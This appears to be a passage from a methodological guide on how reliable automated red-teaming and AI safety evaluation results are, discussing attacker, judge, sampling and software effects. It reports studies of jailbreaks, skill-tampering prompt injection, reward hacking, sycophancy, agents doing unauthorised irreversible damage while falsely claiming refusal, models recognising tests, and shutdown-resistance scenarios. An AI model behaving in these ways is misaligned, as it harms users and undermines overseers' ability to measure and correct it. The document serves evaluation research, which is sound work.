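These partial η² values describe only the particular models in the experiment. Adding one strong attacker, GPT-5, raised the attacker's value from 0.28 to 0.39. The values aren't shares of the total variance, since those in the third row add up to 2.28. They also aren't variance components, which a tester could divide by the number of attackers to plan a larger test.

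The target mattered more relative to the attacker when deliberately unsafe targets were included, as expected, since they widen the differences between targets. The target's partial η² is nonetheless lower with the unsafe targets (0.52) than without them (0.86), because partial η² also depends on the unexplained variation, which changed. Dividing partial η² by one minus itself gives the ratio of a factor's variation to the unexplained variation. With all targets included, this ratio is 1.07 for the target and 0.40 for the attacker, so the target's effect was 2.7 times the attacker's. With only the normal targets, the ratios are 6.1 and 2.8, and the target's effect was 2.2 times the attacker's.

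The modified versions therefore increased the target's effect relative to the attacker's, but they increased the unexplained variation even more. One probable cause is that the choice of attacker and judge affects normal and modified targets differently, and a statistical model without interaction terms counts that difference as unexplained variation.

The third row is the relevant one for someone choosing between ordinary models, and there the attacker matters nearly as much as the target. The 95% intervals are 0.65 to 0.81 for the attacker and 0.81 to 0.90 for the target, so they just about touch. This row may not apply to other tests, since it comes from eight scenarios and three targets from one model family.

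A more capable attacker wasn't always better at telling safe targets from unsafe ones. With a 35-billion-parameter attacker and judge, a run against the normal version of the smallest target scored as safer than a run against the modified version 97% of the time. With a 122-billion-parameter attacker and the same judge, this fell to 89%. Gautam and colleagues attribute the drop to the stronger attacker lowering the normal version's scores, while the modified version's scores were already near the bottom of the scale. With ten runs per version, the interval around the 89% is 71% to 100%, but the rate also fell for the two larger targets.

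They also applied their checks to Petri. For its concerning-behaviour score, the partial η² of the attacker and of the judge never exceeded 0.16, while the target's was 0.81 among normal targets. The Petri analysis compared only the two largest Qwen attackers, while the SimpleAudit analysis included four, some of them much weaker. A narrower range of attackers would lower the attacker's partial η² in any tool, so the low value for Petri doesn't necessarily mean that it depends less on the attacker than SimpleAudit does.

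In Petri results from more recent models, the attacker clearly affects the scores. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as attackers against two coding agents, one running on DeepSeek V4 Flash and the other on Grok 4.5. It ran 20 campaigns for each combination of attacker and target and averaged three judges' scores on Petri's scale from 1 to 10. Sycophancy here meant supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the attacker, the average sycophancy score was 5.7 for the DeepSeek agent and 3.4 for the Grok agent. With Grok 4.5 as the attacker, the scores were 7.4 and 2.4. The DeepSeek agent was more sycophantic with both attackers, but the gap was about twice as large when Grok 4.5 was the attacker, so the attacker's effect depended on the target.

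### Giving the attacker other information

Slater and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether extra information makes an attacker more effective. In one condition, the attacker could browse a real open-source codebase for inspiration. In another, it could read a related benchmark's abstract and transcripts of the target's behaviour on that benchmark. The effect was largest for reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task.

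| Attacker | Target | No extra information | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

In the last row, the attacker model and the target stay the same, but the average score ranges from 1.3, close to the minimum, to 9.1, close to the maximum, depending on the information provided. Single campaigns in that row without extra information had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so the average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.6. Replacing Grok with GPT-5.6 Sol as the attacker lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.7. Here, changing the attacker or the information affected the result far more than running another 20 campaigns would have.

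Slater and colleagues gave the attackers only the benchmark's abstract, without the transcripts, and this produced most of the increase. The attackers therefore didn't need to learn the target's habits from the transcripts to achieve most of the gain. The abstract probably helped by describing what kind of situation leads to reward hacking. A single paragraph of background can change the measured rate, even if it contains nothing about the target.

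The increase also depended on how the goal was worded. In a repeat of the experiment with another team's goals for reward hacking, the transcripts no longer had a clear effect, but the codebase that team used still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs.

Extra information had no consistent effect on the other two behaviours, harmful compliance and sycophancy, but it may still have affected individual pairs. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the attacker, access to the codebase lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy score from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0, which reversed the order of the two targets. The new order could be due to chance, because the intervals for 4.1 and 5.0 overlap. But a test of whether the effect of information on sycophancy differed between pairs gave a p-value of 0.001. Averaging over all four pairs would hide such differences.

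The information given to an attacker can determine whether it takes part at all. In the tests of harmful compliance, OpenAI's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol as a possible cybersecurity risk when it had no extra information or had the transcripts, but not when it had the codebase. Slater and colleagues left this attacker out of their analysis of that behaviour. Counting the blocked campaigns as failed attacks would have made the targets look much less safe when the attacker had the codebase, simply because the attacker was not blocked in that condition.

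These results come only from coding tasks, with 20 campaigns per combination. The three judges were all automated and agreed only moderately. Still, the increase with transcripts appeared in all four pairs and was much larger than the uncertainty in the averages.

It is less clear why the codebase reduced reward hacking. Slater and colleagues suggest that it may have restricted the attacker to a scenario less suited to drawing out the behaviour. Alternatively, the target may take fewer shortcuts when the task looks real. In the two pairs where the codebase clearly lowered the score, the judges' average realism ratings also rose, from 6.8 to 8.3 and from 6.3 to 7.5. If the scenario was less suitable, the lower score underestimates how often the target can be made to cheat, but if realism made the difference, it may be the better estimate of what the target does in ordinary use.

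## How much results change with the target's sampling and the wording of prompts

Even with a fixed attack, results depend on the target's sampling and the wording the tester chose. Most measurements of these effects come from plain requests, fixed attacks or ordinary tasks, so they apply more directly to replays than to live campaigns.

### Sending the same request again

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests without jailbreaks to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

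Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received at least two different labels across the 20 answers. A single answer with a different label counts as a flip, so this rate rises with the number of answers. With five answers at each temperature, the average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

The flip rate also depends on how finely the judge sorts the answers. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average rate over 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Consistency also varied by topic. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label for 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 22% of the requests about hacking, and none of the 15 about self-harm. A test without copyright requests would probably have had a noticeably lower flip rate.

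Some of the flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 had 81 flips at that temperature. It gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of those sets. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, that inconsistency would account for about 50 of the 81 flips. With Llama 3.1, the judge gave mixed labels to only 1 of 643 identical sets, so the judge's share of the 7.8% is hard to estimate.

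Larsen recommends at least three answers per request for a benchmark and at least ten for a decision about deployment. This advice is based on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and on how often the majority label in a small sample matched the majority label of all 20 answers. The two matched 92.5% of the time with one answer, 95.1% with three and 97.8% with ten. The ten answers were half of the 20 they were compared with, which inflates the last figure. The 20 answers also mix four temperatures, whereas a tester normally uses one. At temperature 1, three answers matched the majority of five only 94.8% of the time.

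A majority label is also the wrong thing to estimate in red-teaming, because red-teamers want to find harmful answers even when most answers are refusals. If a model complies with a request 30% of the time, its majority label is "refusal", and Larsen's calculation counts a sample that shows only refusals as correct. In Larsen's data, a model fully complied at least once in 20 answers for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. For half of those, the expected number of attempts until a harmful answer was two or fewer. Requests that succeed once in a thousand attempts, which Angell and colleagues found to be common in small models, would mostly go unnoticed in 20 answers.

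### How often one attack works

Under the stricter criterion used by Monteuuis and colleagues, an attack succeeds only if all k evaluations label the response harmful. They applied it to four attack methods and five open targets with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Raising k from one to ten lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

The drop disappeared when Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero. The judge had been giving different labels to the same responses. So although the drop looks like evidence that many attacks work only some of the time, it doesn't show whether the target would comply again.

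They also varied the target's temperature, which changed success rates by at most 18 points and in no consistent direction. They conclude that papers don't need to report it, but the experiment seems too small to support that. With ten goals and five attacker seeds, each rate is based on 50 attacks. The difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a real effect of several points. They point out that their targets had relatively limited safety training, so commercial models may behave differently.

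If the criterion were applied to ten repeated replies from the target, an attack that works 80% of the time would usually count as a failure, even though it would be very useful to an adversary, because it has only an 11% chance of succeeding all ten times.

Reporting an attack's success rate is more informative. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) do this in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, where they call an attack's expected success over repeated trials its discoverability. They generated 384 attacks on a simulated application and ran each one 50 times. Many success rates were close to zero, but some attacks worked fairly often.

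The average discoverability equals the ordinary one-attempt success rate, so the tester can report both. The individual rates show whether most attacks work occasionally or a few work nearly always, which is how the earlier targets A and B differed. Even 50 trials give only a rough estimate for each attack. If an attack works half the time, the standard error is 7 percentage points, and an attack that never works in 50 trials could still have a true rate of almost 6%.

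Freenor and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge, so their success rates are of little use for current models. The judge also ran at temperature 1, so its inconsistency affects every rate. The method works with any target, as long as the tester can replay attacks.

### Agents that do damage only sometimes

An agent can cause harm by chance even when nobody is attacking it. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran agents based on nine models 2,128 times, all at a temperature of 0.6, across 20 tasks involving a simulated company's customer-service and IT databases. After each run, a program compared the database with its starting state to find irreversible changes outside the task. Because there was no attacker or AI judge, the variation came almost entirely from the agents.

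In one task, the agent had to stop and wait for a board's approval before changing a system. Llama 3.3 70B did damage in 12 of 16 runs, gpt-oss-120b in 12 of 32, Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 of 32 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 16. In its 12 damaging runs, the Llama agent also declared that it had refused, so a judge relying on that declaration would have scored those runs as safe. The highest rate of damage for any model on any task was 75%.

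A single run would therefore often miss the problem. In the 13 combinations that produced damage during development, the chance of a clean run averaged 80%. This probably understates the difficulty, because a combination counted only if at least one of its eight runs did damage, which would exclude most combinations that do damage once in a hundred runs. The chance was 57.5% for five combinations with models that Khurdi had held back for confirmation, but Khurdi had decided in advance that fewer than eight combinations would be too few.

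The title describes these tasks better than agents in general. Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would often happen at intermediate rates, because tasks that always or never go wrong can't show whether damage is a matter of chance. None of the five held-back combinations failed every time, but this is compatible with up to 45% of all damaging combinations failing every time. In Luettgau and colleagues' test of AI agents, described earlier, most tasks succeeded in all ten repeats or failed in all ten.

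More capable models did damage on fewer tasks. Llama 3.1 8B did damage on 7 of the 20, and each of the four most capable models on only one. However, Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in only 16% of runs on the one task where it did any, so a single run would miss the damage 84% of the time.

Khurdi also calculated an intraclass correlation, the share of variance due to lasting differences between combinations of model and task. It was 0.21 for damage across the 100 combinations from the later models, so most of the variation was between runs of the same combination. An earlier benchmark, ClawsBench, reported 0.48. Khurdi warns against comparing the two figures directly, because ClawsBench used continuous scores and damage is a yes-or-no outcome.

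### How a stable total can hide changing results

In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) seem at first to have found the opposite. They tampered with "skills", reusable packages of instructions and files, and tested agents that read them. They ran 60 of their 155 cases three times with GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The attacks succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 of the 60 cases, and Jin and colleagues conclude that the overall rate is reasonably stable. The attacks were fixed and a rule-based program checked the outcomes, so here too the agent was the main source of variation.

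The two runs with 25 successes did not have the same 25, as the results for each type of risk show.

| Type of risk (10 cases each) | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced trust in context | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Exceeding authorisation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Execution and runtime | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Data boundaries | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Memory and audit | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Knowledge and supply chain | 4 | 1 | 3 |
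| Total | 25 | 25 | 29 |

Between the first and second runs, two types gained a total of six successes and three types lost a total of six. At least 12 of the 60 cases therefore changed outcome, and more did if some changes cancelled out within a type.

The relationship between the total and the individual changes is simple. If an attack on a goal succeeds with probability p, the variance of its outcome is p(1 − p). Two runs disagree on that goal if the first succeeds and the second fails, or the other way round, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Adding this up over independent goals gives:

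expected number of changed outcomes = 2 × variance of the total number of successes

The variance of 25, 25 and 29 is 5.3, so about 11 cases should change between two runs, which is close to the minimum of 12 that did. In the 40-goal example, the success counts of 12, 9, 15, 11 and 13 have a variance of 5. Two of those runs would differ on about 10 goals on average, even when their totals are as close as 12 and 11.

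As the number of goals in a test grows, the overall rate varies less between runs, even though more individual outcomes change. The number of changed outcomes rises in proportion to the number of goals, while the standard deviation of the total rises only with the square root of that number. Larsen's figures for temperature 1 imply that roughly 10% of the 876 requests would change label between two runs. Even if every change were between safe and unsafe, the standard deviation of the overall rate would be only about 0.8 percentage points.

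Jin and colleagues' repeats therefore support a claim about the success rate but not about which attacks work. Suppose a developer changes the target to fix the failures, then retests only the 12 goals that succeeded in the first run of the 40-goal example. About five of them would fail this time even if the change did nothing, and the developer might mistake this for an improvement. Retesting all 40 goals avoids the error because it also counts goals that failed the first time but succeed now.

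Jin and colleagues tried a defence on the same 60 cases. Adding written safety guidance reduced successful attacks from 25 to 18. Given the variance across the repeats, the difference between two ordinary runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.3 cases (the square root of 2 × 5.3), so a drop of seven is probably more than chance. But they ran the defence only once, and three runs give a poor estimate of the variance.

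### Equivalent wordings

Messing's study measures the effect of wording on the models being tested only for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Across four equivalent wordings of the instructions, the average score ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. This effect is small, but the exam questions stayed the same and each had a correct answer. An attacker has more freedom in interpreting a goal, so its results could depend more on the wording.

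In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the wording of the judge's instructions alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score, compared with 43.8% for the choice of judge. The 141 responses being judged never changed, so the analysis doesn't show that a target would respond in the same way to a reworded request.

Wording also mattered more than its main effect suggests, because interactions between wording and judge made up another 12.4% of the variance.

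Messing's percentages are shares of the variance of an average score. They can't be compared with Larsen's flip rates, which count requests with at least one change, or with the variance components for single outcomes in the constructed example.

### Changes that make a different test

A rewording is equivalent only if it leaves the task the same. Gringras gave models the same benchmark questions with and without the answer options. Removing the options changes the task from picking an answer to producing one from memory, and it lowered the MMLU score by 9.2 percentage points. MMLU scores across Messing's four equivalent wordings differed by at most 1.4 points. The two figures are at least roughly comparable, although the models were different.

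Removing the multiple-choice options had the opposite effect on two safety benchmarks, raising measured safety by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy. The top scorer on the sycophancy test also changed, from GPT-5.2 with the options to Claude Opus 4.6 without them. Some of these differences may come from the scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge marked the others.

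Testers can make such a change without noticing. Of the three scaffolds Gringras tested, two lowered measured safety by only 0.8 points on average. The third, which splits each question into parts and passes them to separate calls of the model, lowered it by 7.3. Gringras examined 150 inputs to this scaffold and found markers for answer options in 75 of them. After the split, at most five of the inputs at any position still had these markers. Most of the calls therefore received an open-ended question, and only the final call received the options again. The 7.3-point drop can't be attributed to delegation alone, because the scaffold also changed the question.

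Whether a different scaffold counts as an equivalent condition depends on the claim. Messing treats scaffolds like different wordings in a reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents that work on a command line. The published confidence intervals, which count only variation between reruns, separated 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also counted how models' scores varied with the scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16. As in Hardy and colleagues' analysis of leaderboards, counting this extra variation suits a claim about models in general but not one about a single deployed system.

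Switching benchmarks is a larger change, since each one measures a different behaviour. Gringras first calculated that, across 62,808 responses from six models, the benchmark explained 19.3% of the variance in outcomes, the model 8.1% and the scaffold 0.4%. The October 2026 revision excludes 2,696 faulty records and gives the benchmark a share of 15.1%, with the scaffold's share almost unchanged. The models were leading ones in February 2026, but newer versions have since replaced several of them.

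Much of the benchmark's 15% share reflects the sycophancy test, on which only about a third of the answers counted as safe, compared with 71% over all four benchmarks in the original data. Replacing that test with an easier one would shrink the share without making any model's score more reliable, so the share doesn't mean that 15% of a safety score is error. Differences in difficulty, like other shared effects, largely cancel out in a ranking, but Gringras also found that the order of the models changes from one benchmark to the next.

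## Judge errors and other faults that repetition does not remove

Chance differences in sampling and wording, which statisticians call noise, push results in both directions, so they tend to average out over enough runs and phrasings. A bias pushes every result in the same direction, and averaging doesn't reduce it. In the 40-goal example, the mean of five runs had a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and a hundred runs would bring this down to 0.6. If the judge adds 5 points to the success rate in every run, both means are 5 points too high, but the hundred-run mean has an interval of only about one point either way, which excludes the true rate.

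### How a safe target can fail

A judge can miss a real success or raise a false alarm. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of real failures that it wrongly flags. A campaign counts as a success if it really succeeded and the judge noticed, or if it really failed and the judge flagged it anyway. Adding the two probabilities gives:

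measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a target has a true success rate of 2% and passes if its rate is below 5%. The judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes, so it is right about 95% of the time. The expected measured rate is 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 5%, or 6.7%, so the target fails at that rate. With 7 measured successes in 100 campaigns, the Wilson interval would be 3.4% to 13.7%, which is inconclusive. With 67 in 1,000, it would be 5.3% to 8.4%, which seems to show that the target is over the limit. On average, 49 of those 67 successes would be false alarms.

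The same judge would make a very unsafe target look safer than it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge overestimates the success rate when the true rate is below a threshold and underestimates it above that threshold. The threshold is the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, it is 5 / (5 + 10), or 33%.

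A tester who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI judges. The tester has to estimate the judge's error rates from human-labelled transcripts, which adds uncertainty. With 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, the corrected 2% has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, even with 1,000 campaigns. Nearly all of it comes from the false-alarm rate, because 5 false alarms among 100 failures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 11%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take almost 5,000 labelled failures.

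When the measured rate is low, it takes less work to have a person read every flagged transcript and remove the false alarms. In the example, there are 67 to read. The person can then check a random sample of the unflagged transcripts for misses. If a sample of 300 contains no real success, misses probably make up less than 1% of the unflagged campaigns.

### Error rates of real judges

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared their judge's verdicts with human labels on 600 responses to jailbreaks. The judge counted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The miss rate was 33% for biology and 11.4% for cyberattacks, so a target's apparent weak spots would depend partly on the judge.

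A judge that misses this much makes a high threshold much stricter than it looks. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the goals in a domain. At the judge's overall error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of the goals to reach a measured 75%. Their counts, such as the 63 universal jailbreaks that random search found for Grok 4.5, are therefore probably too low. The size of the effect is uncertain because they checked the judge on Grok 4.3, not Grok 4.5. They also drew two thirds of the sample so that the judge had flagged half of the responses in that part. If the judge flagged fewer than half of all responses, its overall miss rate is higher than in the sample.

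A judge's error rates on one attack or target may not apply to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models under several attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four established safety judges did little better than chance. One of them correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. The title overstates the problem for most tests, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the clear refusals that are easy to judge.

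On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. Adding a second judge is a good way to find doubtful transcripts, but people still have to label some of the transcripts on which the judges agree.

### Changing only the judge

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) kept the attacks and responses fixed and changed only the judge. The study ran 25 categories of attack against three models using Garak, an open-source scanner that sends lists of attack prompts to a model. Most of Garak's built-in judges are rules that look for certain words or patterns. The study scored about 23,000 responses twice, once with Garak's default judges and once with Grok 4.1.

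The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97%. Repeating the scan wouldn't have revealed this, because a rule always gives the same label to the same response.

Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the responses in the 22 unstable categories to find out which judge was better. GPT-5.2's labels matched Grok's 89% of the time and those of Garak's judges 72% of the time, although Garak's judges matched GPT-5.2 more often in four categories. A majority vote of three language models did slightly worse than Grok alone, at 88%.

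These percentages measure agreement with another AI judge, which may share some of Grok's mistakes. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. That is reassuring, but 200 responses provide few labels per category. In the category with 97% disagreement, Garak's rule matched GPT-5.2 2% of the time. A mismatch this large suggests different definitions of success more than scattered errors.

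Erez and colleagues also report that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. They set this range equal to the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, so it is a worst case that would occur only if every disagreement went the same way.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports an even larger gap. One of its eight attacks translates a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu, and translates the answer back. The researchers tried this attack on three open models with 50 requests each. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A model judge that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the responses from one target and found that 31 only translated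 the request back into English.

No single adjustment would reconcile the judges. A third judge, a trained classifier, scored the translation attack at 62.7%, compared with 2.7% from the model judge. But it scored an attack based on fictional stories at 0%, compared with 37.3% from the model judge. Nobody had checked the model judge against independent human labels, so that 2.7% may not be exactly right either.

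False alarms also accumulate when one flagged attempt is enough for a goal to count as a success. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, 50 attempts at a goal produce at least one false alarm 39.5% of the time (1 − 0.99^50). In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relies on many attempts had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after correction for false alarms. Testers should therefore measure the judge's error rate for the whole procedure, for example by having a person check the flagged response for each goal.

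### Rotating the judges

When several judges are available but the budget covers only one judgement per response, the tester can rotate them. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, derive the benefit by splitting the variance of an average score. With n scenarios, m responses per scenario and K judges drawn from a panel of T, it is:

variance = σ²(g)/n + σ²(c)/(n × m) + σ²(e)/(n × m × K) + σ²(j)/K × (T − K)/(T − 1)

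Here g stands for differences between scenarios, c for the target's sampling, e for the remaining noise and j for lasting differences in how strict the judges are. The last term contains neither n nor m, so adding scenarios and responses doesn't reduce it. It disappears only when the evaluation uses the whole panel of judges.

Zhu and colleagues measured the variance components on MT-Bench, the set of open-ended questions that Anand also analysed. For GPT-5.2's answers to 80 questions, with one response each and one judge from a panel of five, the first three terms add up to 0.016 and the judge term is 0.339, equivalent to standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.58 points on a ten-point scale. Doubling the number of questions would halve the 0.016 but leave the 0.339 unchanged.

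To rotate the judges, the tester shuffles the responses and then gives the first to judge 1, the second to judge 2, and so on, starting again after the last judge. Every judge scores an equal share, so the result averages over strict and lenient judges. For example, suppose three judges would measure success rates of 20%, 26% and 35% on the same campaigns. With rotation, the expected rate is their average, 27%, and each campaign still needs only one judgement.

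Zhu and colleagues compared five models and tested how often each method's top-ranked model differed from the full panel's.

| Method | Wrong model first, 5 judgements per question | Wrong model first, 50 judgements per question |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% | about 50% |
| Random judge for each response | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five judges on each response | 27% | 2.5% |
| Rotation | 20% | 0.2% |

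Rotation beats having all five judges score each response because the same budget then covers five times as many responses. However, it recovers only the panel's average opinion, so any mistake that all the judges share remains. A judge may also favour one target. On a benchmark of mental health support, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every other model lower than the panel did, but scored its own answers 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale. Rotation dilutes such favouritism without removing it. These scores were for quality, so the components may differ in size for safety judgements.

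### When judge error cancels between two targets

If the judge has the same sensitivity and the same false-alarm rate on both targets, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives:

measured difference = (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × true difference

With the earlier judge, true rates of 2% and 10% become measured rates of 6.7% and 13.5%. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from 8 points to 6.8, so it takes more campaigns to detect. Gautam and colleagues' argument that much of their judges' influence cancels in a comparison depends on each judge having the same false positive and false negative rates on both targets. Equal overall accuracy isn't enough, as we saw with the judge that was right 80% of the time on both targets.

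*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that AI judges can rank two models in the wrong order when their error rates differ between the models. Two judges marked biology exam answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw marks put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with error rates from a single set of labels made the result worse, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

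The tester therefore needs a human-labelled sample of transcripts from each target. Prediction-powered inference uses this sample more robustly than the 1978 formula does. It starts with the sample's success rate according to the human labels, then adds an adjustment for how much the judge's rate over all transcripts differs from its rate in the sample. The adjustment gets less weight when the judge is worse. In Fiedler's biology test, the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13.7 to 14.9 points, about three times the true difference. With such a poor judge, finding another judge is better than relying on a correction.

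### Faults in the test software

Standard errors are also wrong if the software makes supposedly separate campaigns depend on each other. This can happen when an attacker keeps its memory between campaigns. What it learns on one goal then helps it on the next, and one lucky discovery can affect all later results. Warning signs include messages that refer to an earlier campaign and, if the goals are in random order, a success rate that rises from earlier campaigns to later ones. Starting every campaign with an empty memory fixes this.

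If the tester wants the attacker to learn across campaigns, each chain of campaigns counts as one trial. With m campaigns per chain and a correlation of ρ between any two outcomes in a chain, the effective number of campaigns is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Forty campaigns in chains of five, with a correlation of 0.5, carry as much information as about 13 independent ones. At a success rate of 30%, the standard error is then 12.5 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for 40 independent campaigns.

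Cached responses can make results look more precise than they are. To save money, some test software stores each response and returns it when the same request is repeated, so ten runs may be one run copied ten times. In the 40-goal example, a tester who counted 400 campaigns would calculate a standard error of 2.3 points, while the real one is still 7.2. Short replies can match without a cache, as Claude Haiku 4.5's nearly always did at temperature zero, but long conversations that match word for word at normal temperature almost certainly come from one. Replies that arrive almost instantly are another sign. The tester can switch the cache off or make the software store responses separately for each run. Prompt caching, which many providers use, does not cause this problem because it reuses only the processing of the input, and the model still generates a new answer.

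Failed calls can make a target look safer than it is. If the provider returns an error and the software records an empty response, many judges will count it as a refusal. Suppose the true success rate is 30% and a fifth of the campaigns fail this way. The measured rate is then 24%, just under the 25% pass mark. Keyword matching can cause the opposite error, because an error message usually contains no refusal phrase. Many empty transcripts, or a success rate that drops when the provider is busy, are signs of failed calls. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends logging every failed call and retry, which lets the tester separate failures from refusals.

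*A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded proprietary models partly because providers can update them without notice. The usual sign of such an update is a sudden change in results between two dates when the settings stayed the same. The tester should log the exact version name that the provider returns with each response and use a dated version where one exists. Since the name may stay the same when the model changes, the tester also needs the replays recommended for the pilot. To check the judge separately, the tester can have it rescore a fixed set of transcripts at the start of each run, since a shift in those scores means that the judge has changed.

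### Targets that recognise the test

Suppose a target recognises 80% of campaigns as tests and never misbehaves in them, but attacks succeed in 20% of the others. The measured success rate is then 4%, and running more campaigns would only make that estimate more precise.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures whether a model recognises tests by counting how often it mentions being tested in its reasoning or answers, and by asking it to tell tests from real use. Neither method measures how much recognition biases the results, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention a test without acting differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites a case in which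 an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tested how realistic Petri's campaigns look by showing a judge one Petri transcript and one transcript of real coding work, and asking which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would choose Petri's half the time. It chose Petri's 4.6% of the time with ordinary Petri, and 32.8% when the attacker could use real system messages, tool definitions and code.

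The added realism didn't significantly change how often the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on impossible coding tasks. If the model had been hiding this behaviour in obvious tests, the rate should have risen. In Slater and colleagues' similar experiment, real code lowered the scores in some pairs, which also gives no sign of hiding. But the judge could still spot the more realistic campaigns two times out of three, so the target may have spotted them too. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is or isn't being tested.

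Testers with access to a model's internals can estimate the bias more directly. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then altered its internal activations so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. The change in the success rate after such an intervention is an estimate of the bias. Testers without this access can test the same goals at two levels of realism and report the difference in success rate, which may capture only part of the bias.

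More realistic materials help less when the scenario itself makes it obvious that it is a test. Kissane and colleagues tested whether a model would resist being shut down. Using real system messages and tools alone left the share of campaigns mistaken for real use near zero. Rewriting the goal in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. A low success rate in such a scenario is evidence of how the target behaves in tests, but it may not predict how the target would behave in a real shutdown.

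## Calculating how many runs a stable verdict needs

Once a tester has dealt with the faults that repetition can't remove, they can calculate how many runs it takes to make the remaining chance variation unimportant. The number depends on the variance components from the pilot, the claim being tested, and how often the tester will accept a repeat of the test contradicting the first verdict.

A verdict is stable at a given level, say 90%, if an independent repeat of the whole test would reach the same verdict at least 90% of the time. If the test fails a target with probability q, two independent repeats will both fail it or both pass it with probability q² + (1 − q)². For 90% stability, the test must therefore give its less likely verdict no more than about 5% of the time. A test that failed every target would be perfectly stable, so the tester also has to check how often the verdict is wrong.

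### How the variance shrinks

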